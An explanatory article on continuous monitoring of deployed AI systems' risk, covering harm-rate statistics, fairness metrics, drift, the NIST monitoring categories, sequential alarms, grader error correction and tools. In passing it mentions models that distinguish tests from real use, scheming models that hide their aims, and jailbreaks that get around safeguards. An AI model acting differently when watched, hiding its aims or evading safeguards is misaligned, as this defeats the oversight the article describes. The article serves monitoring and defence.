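# Continuous monitoring of risk levels in deployed AI systems

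## What does it mean for the risk of a deployed AI system to change?

Continuous monitoring of a deployed AI system means repeatedly measuring how much harm the system does or makes possible while people are using it. Most current interest is in large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and code, and in the products companies build on them, such as chatbots and coding agents. Developers test these systems before release, but they do so under controlled conditions, and the same input can produce different outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release. The level of harm can also change after it is measured, so a correct measurement from March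 can be out of date by June.

Bengio and colleagues define deployment as putting an AI system into operational use, where real users can reach it. They distinguish the model, which is the trained program, from the system, which is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window, content filters and a connection to the web. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the post-deployment period begins once a system is in partial working operation, so a pilot in one department would count. Its definition of monitoring includes any type of measurement. Tracking change requires at least two measurements, an earlier one (the baseline) and a later one to compare with it, so it is more useful to define post-deployment monitoring as repeated or continuous measurement.

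### Risk, exposure and harm rate

In ordinary speech "risk" can mean a danger or the chance of it. In safety work it combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposed mathematical framework for monitoring AI risk, write this as an expected value:

R = Σ p(ω) × L(ω)

The risk level of a system is its expected harm over a stated period, such as a month. To calculate it, we multiply the probability p(ω) of each possible outcome ω of the system's interaction with the world by the amount of harm L(ω) in that outcome, then add up the results.

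For a product that handles a great many separate requests, the same sum is easier to use in another form. Exposure is how much people use the system, and so how many chances there are for harm. The harm rate is the share of uses (conversations, answers or tasks) in which a defined kind of harmful behaviour occurs. Severity is the average harm that follows from one such occurrence. Then:

risk = exposure × (harm rate × severity, added up over every kind of harm)

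Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month. In 0.1% of them, it gives bad advice that does the user minor harm, counted as 1 unit. In one in 10 million, it gives decisive help with a serious crime, counted as 10,000 units. Each kind of harm adds an expected 10,000 units a month, so the total risk is 20,000 units. The next month, the developer halves the bad advice, but the expected number of serious cases rises from one to three. The risk rises by 75%, to 35,000 units, even though the overall harm rate falls by almost half. If usage had instead doubled while both harm rates stayed the same, the risk would have doubled too.

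The severity figures carry much of the weight in that example, and they are the softest part of it. Banerjee and Raju concede that their own framework observes neither L nor p directly, and that somebody has to specify a scale of harm suited to the field. This is a good reason to report harm rates kind by kind, and to be wary of any single number for "the risk" of a product. (Whether a move from one case to three is more than luck is a statistical matter of its own.)

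Both p and L depend on who uses the system and where, so risk in this sense cannot be a property of the model alone. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues this using the example of phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email often contains nothing malicious. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

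They allow exceptions for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material. They first included non-consensual intimate imagery, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect who consented. The 2024 reply *ai safety is sometimes a model property* objects more generally that some safety measures work best inside the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, but it concerns where to intervene. A refusal trained into a model can lower the risk, but finding out by how much still requires looking at the model in use.

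Older branches of safety engineering assume that a system's risk depends on where and how it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, and calls this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models has mostly been "upstream", meaning it deals with what a model might do in any application, such as explaining how to make a bomb. Monitoring after deployment is downstream work, but developers have mostly assessed these models upstream.

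### What fairness monitoring measures, and what it misses

The best-developed methods for monitoring a deployed system over time come from research on fairness. *Continuous Safety Monitoring*, an online guide for practitioners, lists fairness with security and privacy among the main things to track. A fairness metric compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups of people. Researchers used to compute it once, on a fixed dataset. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) instead treats it as something to check while the system runs, because both the system's decisions and the conditions around it change.

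Two metrics come up constantly. Demographic parity holds when the system gives a certain decision equally often to each group. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, holds when the system gives that decision equally often to each group among people whose true outcome is the same. If Ŷ is the system's decision, Y the true outcome and G the group, a monitor checks that a gap stays within some tolerance ε:

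- demographic parity: |P(Ŷ=1 | G=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | G=0)| ≤ ε
- equalised odds: |P(Ŷ=1 | G=1, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=1 | G=0, Y=y)| ≤ ε, for y=1 and for y=0

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this on live data. The user writes the condition almost as it stands above, and the tool recomputes the probabilities as decisions come in, over either the whole history or a recent window. It issues a warning once the gap exceeds ε. The tool was tested on records from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and whose error rates differed widely between Black and White Americans. It was also tested on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions from December 2025, using a database that EU law requires platforms to fill. Software alone handled over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content,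 the share often dropped below 80% and came close to 100% at weekends, a pattern that a single yearly audit would have missed.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month to each of two groups of users. An update raises the share of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.3% for both groups, so the monthly total rises from 2,000 to 6,000. The gap between the groups' rates is still zero, so no choice of ε would set off the alarm, even though the rate of harmful answers has tripled in both groups.

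The gap between the groups can also widen while total harm falls. If the developer then gets the rate back down to 0.1% for one group and leaves the other at 0.3%, total harm drops by a third and the fairness alarm goes off for the first time. The alarm would be correct, since one group is now worse served than the other, but it doesn't indicate whether the product has become more dangerous.

Fairness researchers have met a related problem, because a system can treat groups equally while performing badly for all of them. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor which gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies equalised odds. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show that methods for enforcing equality between groups often work partly by "levelling down", or making the system worse for the group it served better. In cancer screening,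 this means missing more cancers in one group with no gain for the other. They propose setting a minimum level of performance that the system must meet for every group.

Misuse poses a further difficulty. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victim is someone who never used the chatbot, and the conversation log contains no information about which group the victim belongs to. Equalised odds also requires a true outcome to compare with. Whether a person reoffended is such an outcome, but most free-form text has no obvious equivalent.

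Fairness metrics are still needed, because an average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users write in a minority language, and their harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1% while everyone else's stays at 0.1%. The overall rate rises only to 0.145%, although the rate for those users is ten times what it was. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in real data from US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 records to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then checked the predictions every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The whole dataset covered about 1.7 million operations. Updating the models changed overall performance more than it changed the gaps between groups. When gaps were already shifting, an update closed them in some cases and widened them in others. A developer who monitors only the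 overall level can therefore improve the average and leave a group worse off. It is sensible to report both the harm rate for each group and the gap between groups, although the figures for small groups are noisy. Women made up under 8% of the 2013 operations, and the estimates for them had wide margins of error.

### Where changes come from

"Drift" is the usual word for a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings. It covers several different events, and it helps to sort them by what has changed.

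The simplest case is a change in the model. Suppose a developer retrains it to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the new version, released under the same product name, also refuses fewer harmful ones. The software and instructions around the model can also change while the model stays the same. If a company lets its customer-service bot issue refunds, a mistake that used to produce a wrong sentence now costs money, so severity rises even if the error rate doesn't. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described this as a practical problem because vendors add AI features to existing products faster than customers can arrange to monitor them.

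A system's risk can also change because its users change. One workshop participant wanted to know whether the users were children, doctors or residents in elder care, because that "changes the stakes". If a homework helper built for university students becomes popular with twelve-year-olds, its risk level changes even if its code stays the same. Existing users may also come to trust a system more and check its answers less, so that the same wrong answer does more damage.

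Unlike other users, attackers adapt on purpose. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a system's safeguards), the harm rate can jump within a day. Bengio and colleagues report that accounts of malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed. They also report that more developers now publish such accounts regularly, so some of the increase may come from more publishing rather than more attacks. This problem affects all counts of AI incidents.

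Finally, risk can change because the world changes, even if nobody modifies the system. Davis and colleagues describe a hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, patients and their symptoms were suddenly so different that the model's alerts rose by 43%, which led to its temporary shutdown. More routinely, a chatbot's answer about who holds an office or which medicine is safe can become misinformation overnight when the facts change.

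These causes can lead to one another. For example, a new feature can bring in new users, who then attract attackers. A monitor that records only the harm rate can detect an increase but can't identify its cause. The cause matters because a developer can reverse a model update but not an outside event such as a pandemic.

### How NIST divides up the field

NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to map what people monitor and what they find hard about it. Rao and colleagues, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with 23 papers and sketched a set of categories, partly with the help of three language models that read the abstracts. Between April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, for 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total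 of more than 250.) The collection grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the statements from the workshops and the papers into six categories.

The result is a catalogue of what practitioners and researchers talk about. It doesn't measure how well any monitoring works, and the literature it covers ends well before the current generation of models. It still provides a useful vocabulary. The last column below shows where the risks of most concern for safety, security and misinformation fall. Rao and colleagues put misuse and scheming under security, flattery under human factors, and abuse imagery under compliance. The other placements follow from their definitions.

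| Category | What it covers | Risks that fall there |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | False or invented answers; decline after an update |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Outages of a system that people depend on |
| Human factors | The quality of outputs and how transparent the system is to people | Flattery of users; treating a chatbot as a person |
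| Security | Weakness against attacks and misuse | Jailbreaks; help with cyberattacks; disinformation campaigns; scheming, where a model hides its real aims |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and usage policies | Forbidden uses, such as generating child sexual abuse material |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | False content that reaches very many people |

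None of the six categories in the NIST scheme is called safety or misinformation. An accidental false answer counts as a failure of functionality, the same falsehood requested by a propagandist is a security matter, and its effect on a population is a large-scale impact. Finding out whether a chatbot is spreading more misinformation than last year would therefore require evidence from at least three categories. Definitions of "security" also differ. Bengio and colleagues use the word only for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks on the system or leaks of its code, and count malicious misuse under safety, whereas the NIST scheme includes misuse in security. Two organisations using these different definitions could correctly report opposite trends in "security".

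Despite a category named "large-scale impacts", Rao and colleagues cover only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out indicators for society as a whole, broad economic trends and the spread of AI use. That keeps the subject manageable but omits part of the risk formula, because exposure grows with adoption and much of the harm happens to people and institutions well away from the system. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's own summary of the work, still lists as an open question whether monitoring should follow the level of risk at all. Participants also complained about the pace of change, which can leave standards out of date within a year.

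### What a system can do, how often it does harm, and how much harm results

Much confusion about whether AI is "getting more dangerous" comes from mixing up three quantities. Capability is what a system can do, and how well, under given conditions. The harm rate is how often it behaves harmfully in use. The resulting harm is the effect on people, such as lost money, illness, or a false belief that changes a vote.

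Phishing shows how much capability, harm rate and actual harm can differ. The ability to write a convincing fraudulent email is a capability, and testers can establish it in an afternoon. The share of last month's conversations that produced such emails is a harm rate. Estimating it requires examining production traffic, the real requests that users send and the replies they get, and as Narayanan and Kapoor's example shows, someone who reads only the email may be unable to tell fraud from marketing. The amount of money victims lost depends on spam filters, banks and the victims' own caution, and the developer's logs don't record any of this.

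Capabilities, harm rates and losses can easily move in different directions. A new model may write better phishing emails while its developer reduces the share of conversations that produce them by closing more accounts. Losses may still rise if the criminals move to an open-weight model, which they can download and run without a developer monitoring them. In that case, a capability test would show things getting worse and the developer's harm rate would show them getting better, while the effect on victims would appear only in the losses.

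Capability tests are plentiful, but Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" in which results on standard tests do not reliably predict real-world risk. They also find that systematic data on the frequency and severity of most kinds of AI-related harm remain limited.

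## How can a real rise in risk be told from chance?

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot's harm rate once a week and raises an alarm whenever the test finds an increase at the 5% level. Even if the true rate hasn't changed, each test has a 5% chance of reporting an increase because of which conversations happened to be sampled that week. That is a reasonable standard for a single test, but the developer runs 52 tests a year. If the tests are independent and the true rate stays the same all year, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95 to the power of 52, or about 7%. The developer therefore has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm that year, and should expect two or three.

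Pooling all the data since launch and retesting it every week doesn't solve the problem. The tests overlap, so the 93% figure no longer applies, but each one is still another opportunity for random variation to look like a trend. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with random yes-or-no outcomes whose true rate was 60%. They computed an ordinary lower bound on the rate, which should exceed the true value at most 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. When they recomputed it as the data came in, up to 1,000 outcomes, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

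The obvious fix is to make each test stricter. Running each weekly test at about the 0.1% level keeps the chance of a false alarm during the year under 5%. But stricter tests miss more real increases, and the developer must either decide in advance how many checks to run or give later checks a smaller and smaller share of the allowed error. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections give looser bounds than necessary because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

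### Bounds that allow constant checking

An anytime-valid bound lets a developer check the risk level without planning the checks. An ordinary 95% lower bound limits the chance of overstating the true rate to 5%, but only at one sample size fixed in advance. An anytime-valid bound limits the chance that it *ever* overstates the true rate to 5%, so the developer can recompute it after every conversation and stop whenever they like. However, it is somewhat looser at any given moment than an ordinary bound.

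Podkopaev and Ramdas build an alarm from two bounds. Before launch, the developer measures the harm rate on a labelled sample and computes an upper bound U₀ on the baseline risk. That sample has a fixed size, so an ordinary bound will do. After launch, the developer keeps updating an anytime-valid lower bound L_t on the average risk since launch, where t counts the cases so far. The alarm goes off when

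L_t > U₀ + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the increase that the developer has decided to tolerate. Suppose the upper bound on the baseline harm rate is 2.4% and the tolerance is half a percentage point. The alarm then goes off once the lower bound on the average since launch exceeds 2.9%.

A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is at most 5%.

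The rule has a tolerance because a lot of drift is harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small image classifier on clean handwritten digits, fed it distorted ones and tested for a ten-point rise in its error rate. Only shifting the digit's position consistently set off the alarm, although this arguably looks like the mildest of the distortions they tried. A monitor that reacted to any change in the inputs would probably have gone off for the others too. For rare harms, a tolerance in percentage points makes little sense, since half a point is five times a harm rate of 0.1%. The rule also works with a relative tolerance, where the alarm goes off when L_t exceeds, say, 1.5 times U₀.

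The commentary *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that alarms of this type should become central to monitoring these models, for example to catch abrupt shifts in safety or refusal rates. One difficulty is that the basic method treats cases as independent, but one person who sends the same jailbreak a thousand times provides much less evidence than a thousand separate users. Another is that someone has to determine whether harm occurred in each case.

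### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

People label conversations slowly and at some expense. Language models do it cheaply but make mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two as follows:

1. At each step, the developer draws a large and a small random batch of recent cases.
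2. A grader, such as a language model, labels every case in both batches. People label the small batch only.
3. On the small batch, the developer subtracts the machine's harm rate from the human one. The difference estimates the grader's bias, and the developer adds it to the machine's rate on the large batch.
4. The developer averages these corrected estimates over all steps since launch, computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the average and applies the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

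Suppose the grader flags 6% of 15,000 replies as harmful. Of 1,000 other replies that people also read, the grader flags 5.5% and the people flag 4%. The grader overstates harm by 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.5%.

The estimate is correct on average however bad the grader is, because the same bias appears in both batches and cancels. A bad grader does make the estimate noisier, so the method puts a weight on the machine labels and re-estimates it from recent data. If the machine labels are uninformative, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

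Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which answered questions from medical exams, general-knowledge tests and similar question sets. They counted a wrong answer as the harm. Each step supplied 1 case with a human label and 15 without. From step 200, they introduced questions that a larger model had got wrong. The true average risk passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm near step 500, while a monitor that used only the human labels raised it at about step 530.

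Measured from step 280, that shortens the delay from 250 steps to 220, a modest gain. The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, on average at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, and at step 509 with the weakest. In a separate test on increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, but a monitor with no human labels never raised it.

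These delays would be longer with a stricter limit on false alarms. By default, Zhang and colleagues allow a total false alarm probability of 25%, of which 20 percentage points are assigned to the lower bound. Few developers would accept that high a chance of shutting down a product over a false alarm. The paper analyses a simplified case in which the risk is already too high when monitoring begins. There, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the false alarm probability assigned to the lower bound. Cutting δ from 20% to 5% would nearly double the delay.

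The failure in the test was also a common one. A model this small gets many exam questions wrong, so even one human label per step is informative. If a harm occurred once in 10,000 conversations, nearly all the labels would be "harmless".

### Why an average since launch reacts slowly

Both of these methods track the average risk since launch, so earlier data dilutes a recent change. Suppose a chatbot has a harm rate of 0.1% for a year, with steady usage, and an update then triples it to 0.3%. If the limit is 0.15%, the average since launch takes another four months to reach it, even with perfect measurement. If the same update had come after one month, the average would have reached the limit in ten days. A long period of low risk therefore makes the monitor slower to detect a rise. In the language-model test, 300 steps passed between the change in the questions and the alarm. For the first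 80 of those steps, the average hadn't yet crossed the limit, so the monitor had nothing to detect.

Zhang and colleagues chose the average to catch lasting deterioration rather than momentary violations. That seems defensible for a model that slowly gets worse as the world changes, but the average is much less suited to catching a jailbreak that spreads within a day.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead, using "testing by betting". Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, case after case, that the risk is above the limit. The odds are fair if the risk is exactly at the limit, so against a safe system the gambler can't expect to get richer. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the system isn't safe. After t cases the gambler's wealth is

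M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − r)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − r)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − r))

Here z is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, r is the limit, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the case. The alarm goes off when M_t reaches 1/δ. If the risk never exceeds the limit, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is at most δ.

With a harm rate limit of 1% and a constant bet of 2, each harmless reply multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.98 and each harmful one multiplies it by 2.98. If the true harm rate is 1%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. If it is 3%, wealth typically grows by about 1.3% per reply and reaches 20, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, after about 230 replies.

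Even this test is slower when the change comes late. If the first 1,000 replies have a harm rate of 0.5%, a gambler who keeps betting 2 will typically have less than a millionth of the original stake left. If the rate then jumps to 3%, the alarm takes about 1,340 replies instead of 230. Timans and colleagues reduce the loss by betting nothing while the average harm rate so far is below the limit. But betting resumes only after the average rises above the limit, which takes about 250 replies in this example.

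A sliding window, which drops older cases, reacts faster, but a few unlucky cases can more easily trigger a false alarm. In a test on satellite images from successive years, the betting method raised the alarm soonest among the methods that kept false alarms under control. Comparing the raw running average with the limit led to alarms before the true risk had crossed the limit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe an alternative that starts a new test at every step and raises the alarm as soon as any test does. A recently started test can then detect a late change without earlier data offsetting the evidence. However, this method no longer caps the chance of a false alarm over the system's lifetime. It only guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With one step a day and δ at 5%, that average could be as short as 20 days. A developer who can accept about one false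 alarm every three years would need to set δ near 0.1%, and would also wait longer for true alarms.

A developer who only wants to know whether an update changed the model can send the same prompts to the old and new versions and compare the replies. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a betting test that does this. A scoring function rates each reply, for example for toxicity, and a small neural network learns during the test to tell the two versions' scores apart. The test's hypothetical gambler gains wealth only if the network succeeds, and a tolerance setting shrinks the winnings so that small differences don't set off the alarm. Because both versions receive identical prompts, a change in the users can't be mistaken for a change in the model, but the test also can't detect that users have started asking for worse things.

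### How many conversations it takes to measure a rare harm

For the most serious harms, the main obstacle is sample size. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million conversations a month, the expected number of cases of decisive help with a serious crime rose from one a month to three. Suppose the developer counts one case in the first month and three in the second. If the true rate were the same in both months, at least three of the four cases would still fall in the second month 31% of the time. After a month with one case, the next month would need seven for a test at the 5% level to detect a rise.

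Harmful conversations may still be occurring even if a sample contains none. If a developer examines 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and none is harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.003%, because at that rate a sample of this size has a 5% chance of containing no harmful conversations. For a product with 10 million conversations a month, that rate would mean 300 harmful ones a month. In general, if a random sample of n conversations contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be about 3/n.

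Comparing two periods takes more data than checking one. Suppose the harm rate doubles from p₁ = 0.01% to p₂ = 0.02%, and the developer wants a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real doubling of this size four times out of five. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each period is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The two constants are values from the normal distribution for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is about 185,000 conversations in each period, which would include only about 19 harmful ones before the doubling and 37 after it. For a harm ten times rarer, the developer would need ten times as many conversations. These figures are for one planned comparison, and continuous checking needs more conversations because anytime-valid bounds are looser.

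The choice of bound also matters much more when harm is rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the measured rate. With 1,000 samples and δ at 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which is useless for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. Shrinking it to 0.01 points would take 150 million samples. The margin is so wide because it depends on the range of possible outcomes, 0 to 1, and not on how much they vary, which is very little when harm is rare. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 conversations without harm are enough to put the rate below 0.01%. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, bounds that adapt to the variance were much tighter and triggered alarms after fewer cases.

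Sampling can be more efficient when harm depends on chance in the model's replies. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone sends the same request many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that apparently safe models gave at least one harmful reply to significantly more prompts when sampled repeatedly than when sampled once. Estimating such small probabilities by sampling the deployed model directly takes too many replies, so the paper uses importance sampling. The tester draws replies from a second, less safe model, which produces harmful ones often, and weights each reply by the ratio of its probability under the deployed model to its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe model gives a harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the deployed model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a case.

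The difficulty is building an unsafe model that fails in the same ways as the deployed one. The method also estimates risk only for given prompts, so a developer still needs production traffic to find out how often users send them.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The sample sizes so far assume that every conversation is graded correctly. With hundreds of thousands of conversations, a language model will usually do the grading, and it will make some errors. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it does not flag. The table shows what happens when the true harm rate doubles and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, which means it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations.

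| Per 100,000 conversations | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless but flagged | about 500 | about 500 |
| Share flagged | 0.59% | 0.68% |

The amount of harm has doubled, but the flagged share has risen by only 15%, because most flags are false in both periods. On a chart, this would look like random variation. Detecting the doubling with the same test as before would take about 18,500 conversations per period with a perfect grader, and about 97,000 with this one.

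If the error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. The flagged share p is made up of harmful conversations that the grader catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With θ for the true harm rate,

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both describe it for language-model graders, where sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled. In the example, (0.59% − 0.5%) / 0.895 recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

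The correction depends on the grader's error rates staying the same. Suppose the true harm rate remains at 0.1%, but users start writing slightly differently and the grader now wrongly flags 0.6% of harmless conversations instead of 0.5%. The formula, still using the old figure, would give a harm rate of 0.21%, so the developer would see harm double when it hadn't changed. If the false positive rate fell to 0.4% instead, the estimated harm rate would be negative. Measuring a 0.5% false positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 76,000 harmless conversations that people have checked.

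Good evidence shows that graders' error rates change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined graders that judge whether a model's reply to an attack is harmful. Graders that had done well on ordinary data got worse when the attack, the model or the category of harm changed, in many cases to near chance. Monitoring has to handle these changes because attackers change their methods and developers replace their models.

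*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for graders' errors can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, with two larger models as graders. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When both models' scores were corrected with a single shared calibration, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other, and both 95% confidence intervals were far from zero. The uncorrected scores also wrongly placed Gemma behind, but by a smaller margin. This happened because both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

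Fiedler compared two models, but the same statistics apply when a monitor compares one product at two times and the developer has updated the model in between. Reusing last quarter's calibration then repeats the mistake that put Gemma 33 points behind. Fiedler recommends watching the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller it is, the more it magnifies errors in the calibration. For Gemma's biology answers it was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other. He advises reporting the denominator for each model, along with the difference between models, and making weaker claims when either looks bad. These checks don't catch every error. On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied and the diagnostics looked acceptable, yet the shared correction still gave a confident difference of 6 to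 9 points.

Recalibrating after every update is safer, and Zhang and colleagues' method goes further by collecting new human labels at every step. For rare harms, however, this still requires a large human-labelled sample. Their variance formula implies that, at a true rate of 0.1%, the grader in the table could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 14%, even with unlimited machine labels. Labelling about 16% more conversations by hand would achieve the same reduction.

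Having people read every flagged conversation removes the false positives. In the table, that means reading about 600 conversations out of 100,000, which is manageable. But it doesn't find the harm that the grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercial product in which a set of agents carries out transactions over several turns of conversation. Counted by type of defect, the grader's sensitivity was only about 20%. In one batch, it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged, the correction formula gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity, so it can't recover the missed cases. A report of "0% flagged" from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true rate, and setting one requires people to check unflagged conversations.

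### Inferring where the risk comes from

None of these tests identifies the cause of a rise. Banerjee and Raju propose a framework, CENTRY, for inferring it. CENTRY treats the risks from a product's data, hardware and model as three hidden quantities, and estimates them from the product's inputs and outputs alone. At each step, it predicts the next interaction and measures how improbable the actual one was. It then updates a risk rating for each of the three components and, if a rating exceeds its limit, selects a change to that component.

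Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies confidently, without citing a source, that no special monitoring is needed. CENTRY had given such a reply a probability of only 4%. The updated ratings are 0.977 for the data, 0.011 for the hardware and 0.036 for the model, so CENTRY cuts off a dubious source of documents and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence.

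Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers themselves, including the ones that point to the data. They describe the results as "not observed outcomes or evidence of empirical effectiveness", and they have not tested CENTRY on a large-scale system or a benchmark. The paper contains more than two dozen theorems about topics such as detection delay and false alarms, but each depends on assumptions, such as well-calibrated risk ratings, that users would have to verify for their own product.

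It is also doubtful that inputs and outputs contain enough information for the task. A bad document and a badly trained model can produce the same wrong answer. Banerjee and Raju propose training CENTRY on a database of past failures whose causes investigators have established, and in their example they assume the database includes a similar case. The framework covers changes in the environment, such as new users or new attacks, only indirectly.

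A developer who gets an alarm can learn more by running the previous version of the model on the latest prompts. If the old version also does more harm than it used to, the update is probably not the main cause.

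## What monitoring tools exist, and what does each one measure?

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month. The assistant answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The shop wants to know how often the assistant gives customers false information that costs them money, such as telling them they can't return a faulty kettle, and whether this has become more common.

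To find out, the shop has to log conversations, sample them, grade the sample, check some grades by hand, estimate a harm rate, compare it with a baseline, and escalate if the rate has risen. Tools exist for most of these steps, but few produce a harm rate on their own.

### Logging and sampling

Tracing software records what happens inside a product each time someone uses it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such records, lists what a program should record about each call to a language model, including the length of the request and reply, the reason the reply ended, and an identifier for the conversation. It also has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that replied. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database vendor Greptime, gives the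 example of a program that requests GPT-4o and gets a reply from a particular dated version of that model. If the provider switches to a newer version, the log shows when that happened.

A log like this measures exposure, not harm. By default it omits the text of conversations, so a team can use it to count them but not to assess them. The standard makes recording the text optional and warns that it is likely to include personal data. According to Greptime, most teams end up keeping the text in separate storage with its own access rules and putting only a link in the log.

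Langfuse is an open-source tool for the next steps. Its guide *Evaluate Production Traffic* explains that the user writes a rule combining filters, a sampling rate and one or more graders. The graders score new records that match the rule as they arrive, and Langfuse charts the scores over time. The guide gives 5% as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, the shop would sample 10,000 conversations a month.

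A filter that selects only conversations customers complained about gives the harm rate among complaints, not among all conversations. User ratings have a similar problem. A participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A customer who believes a false statement about refunds has no reason to be unhappy with the assistant, so a conversation containing the harm the shop is looking for may get a good rating.

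### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Many are small enough to run on every message, so companies also use them to block messages. *UniGuard* (2026) compares several open classifiers built for different jobs. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard classify users' messages and models' replies, AgentDoG classifies the sequence of actions an agent takes, and PolicyGuard and DynaGuard check for violations of a stated policy. The shop would probably need a policy classifier, because general content filters aren't meant to catch a polite but false sentence about refunds.

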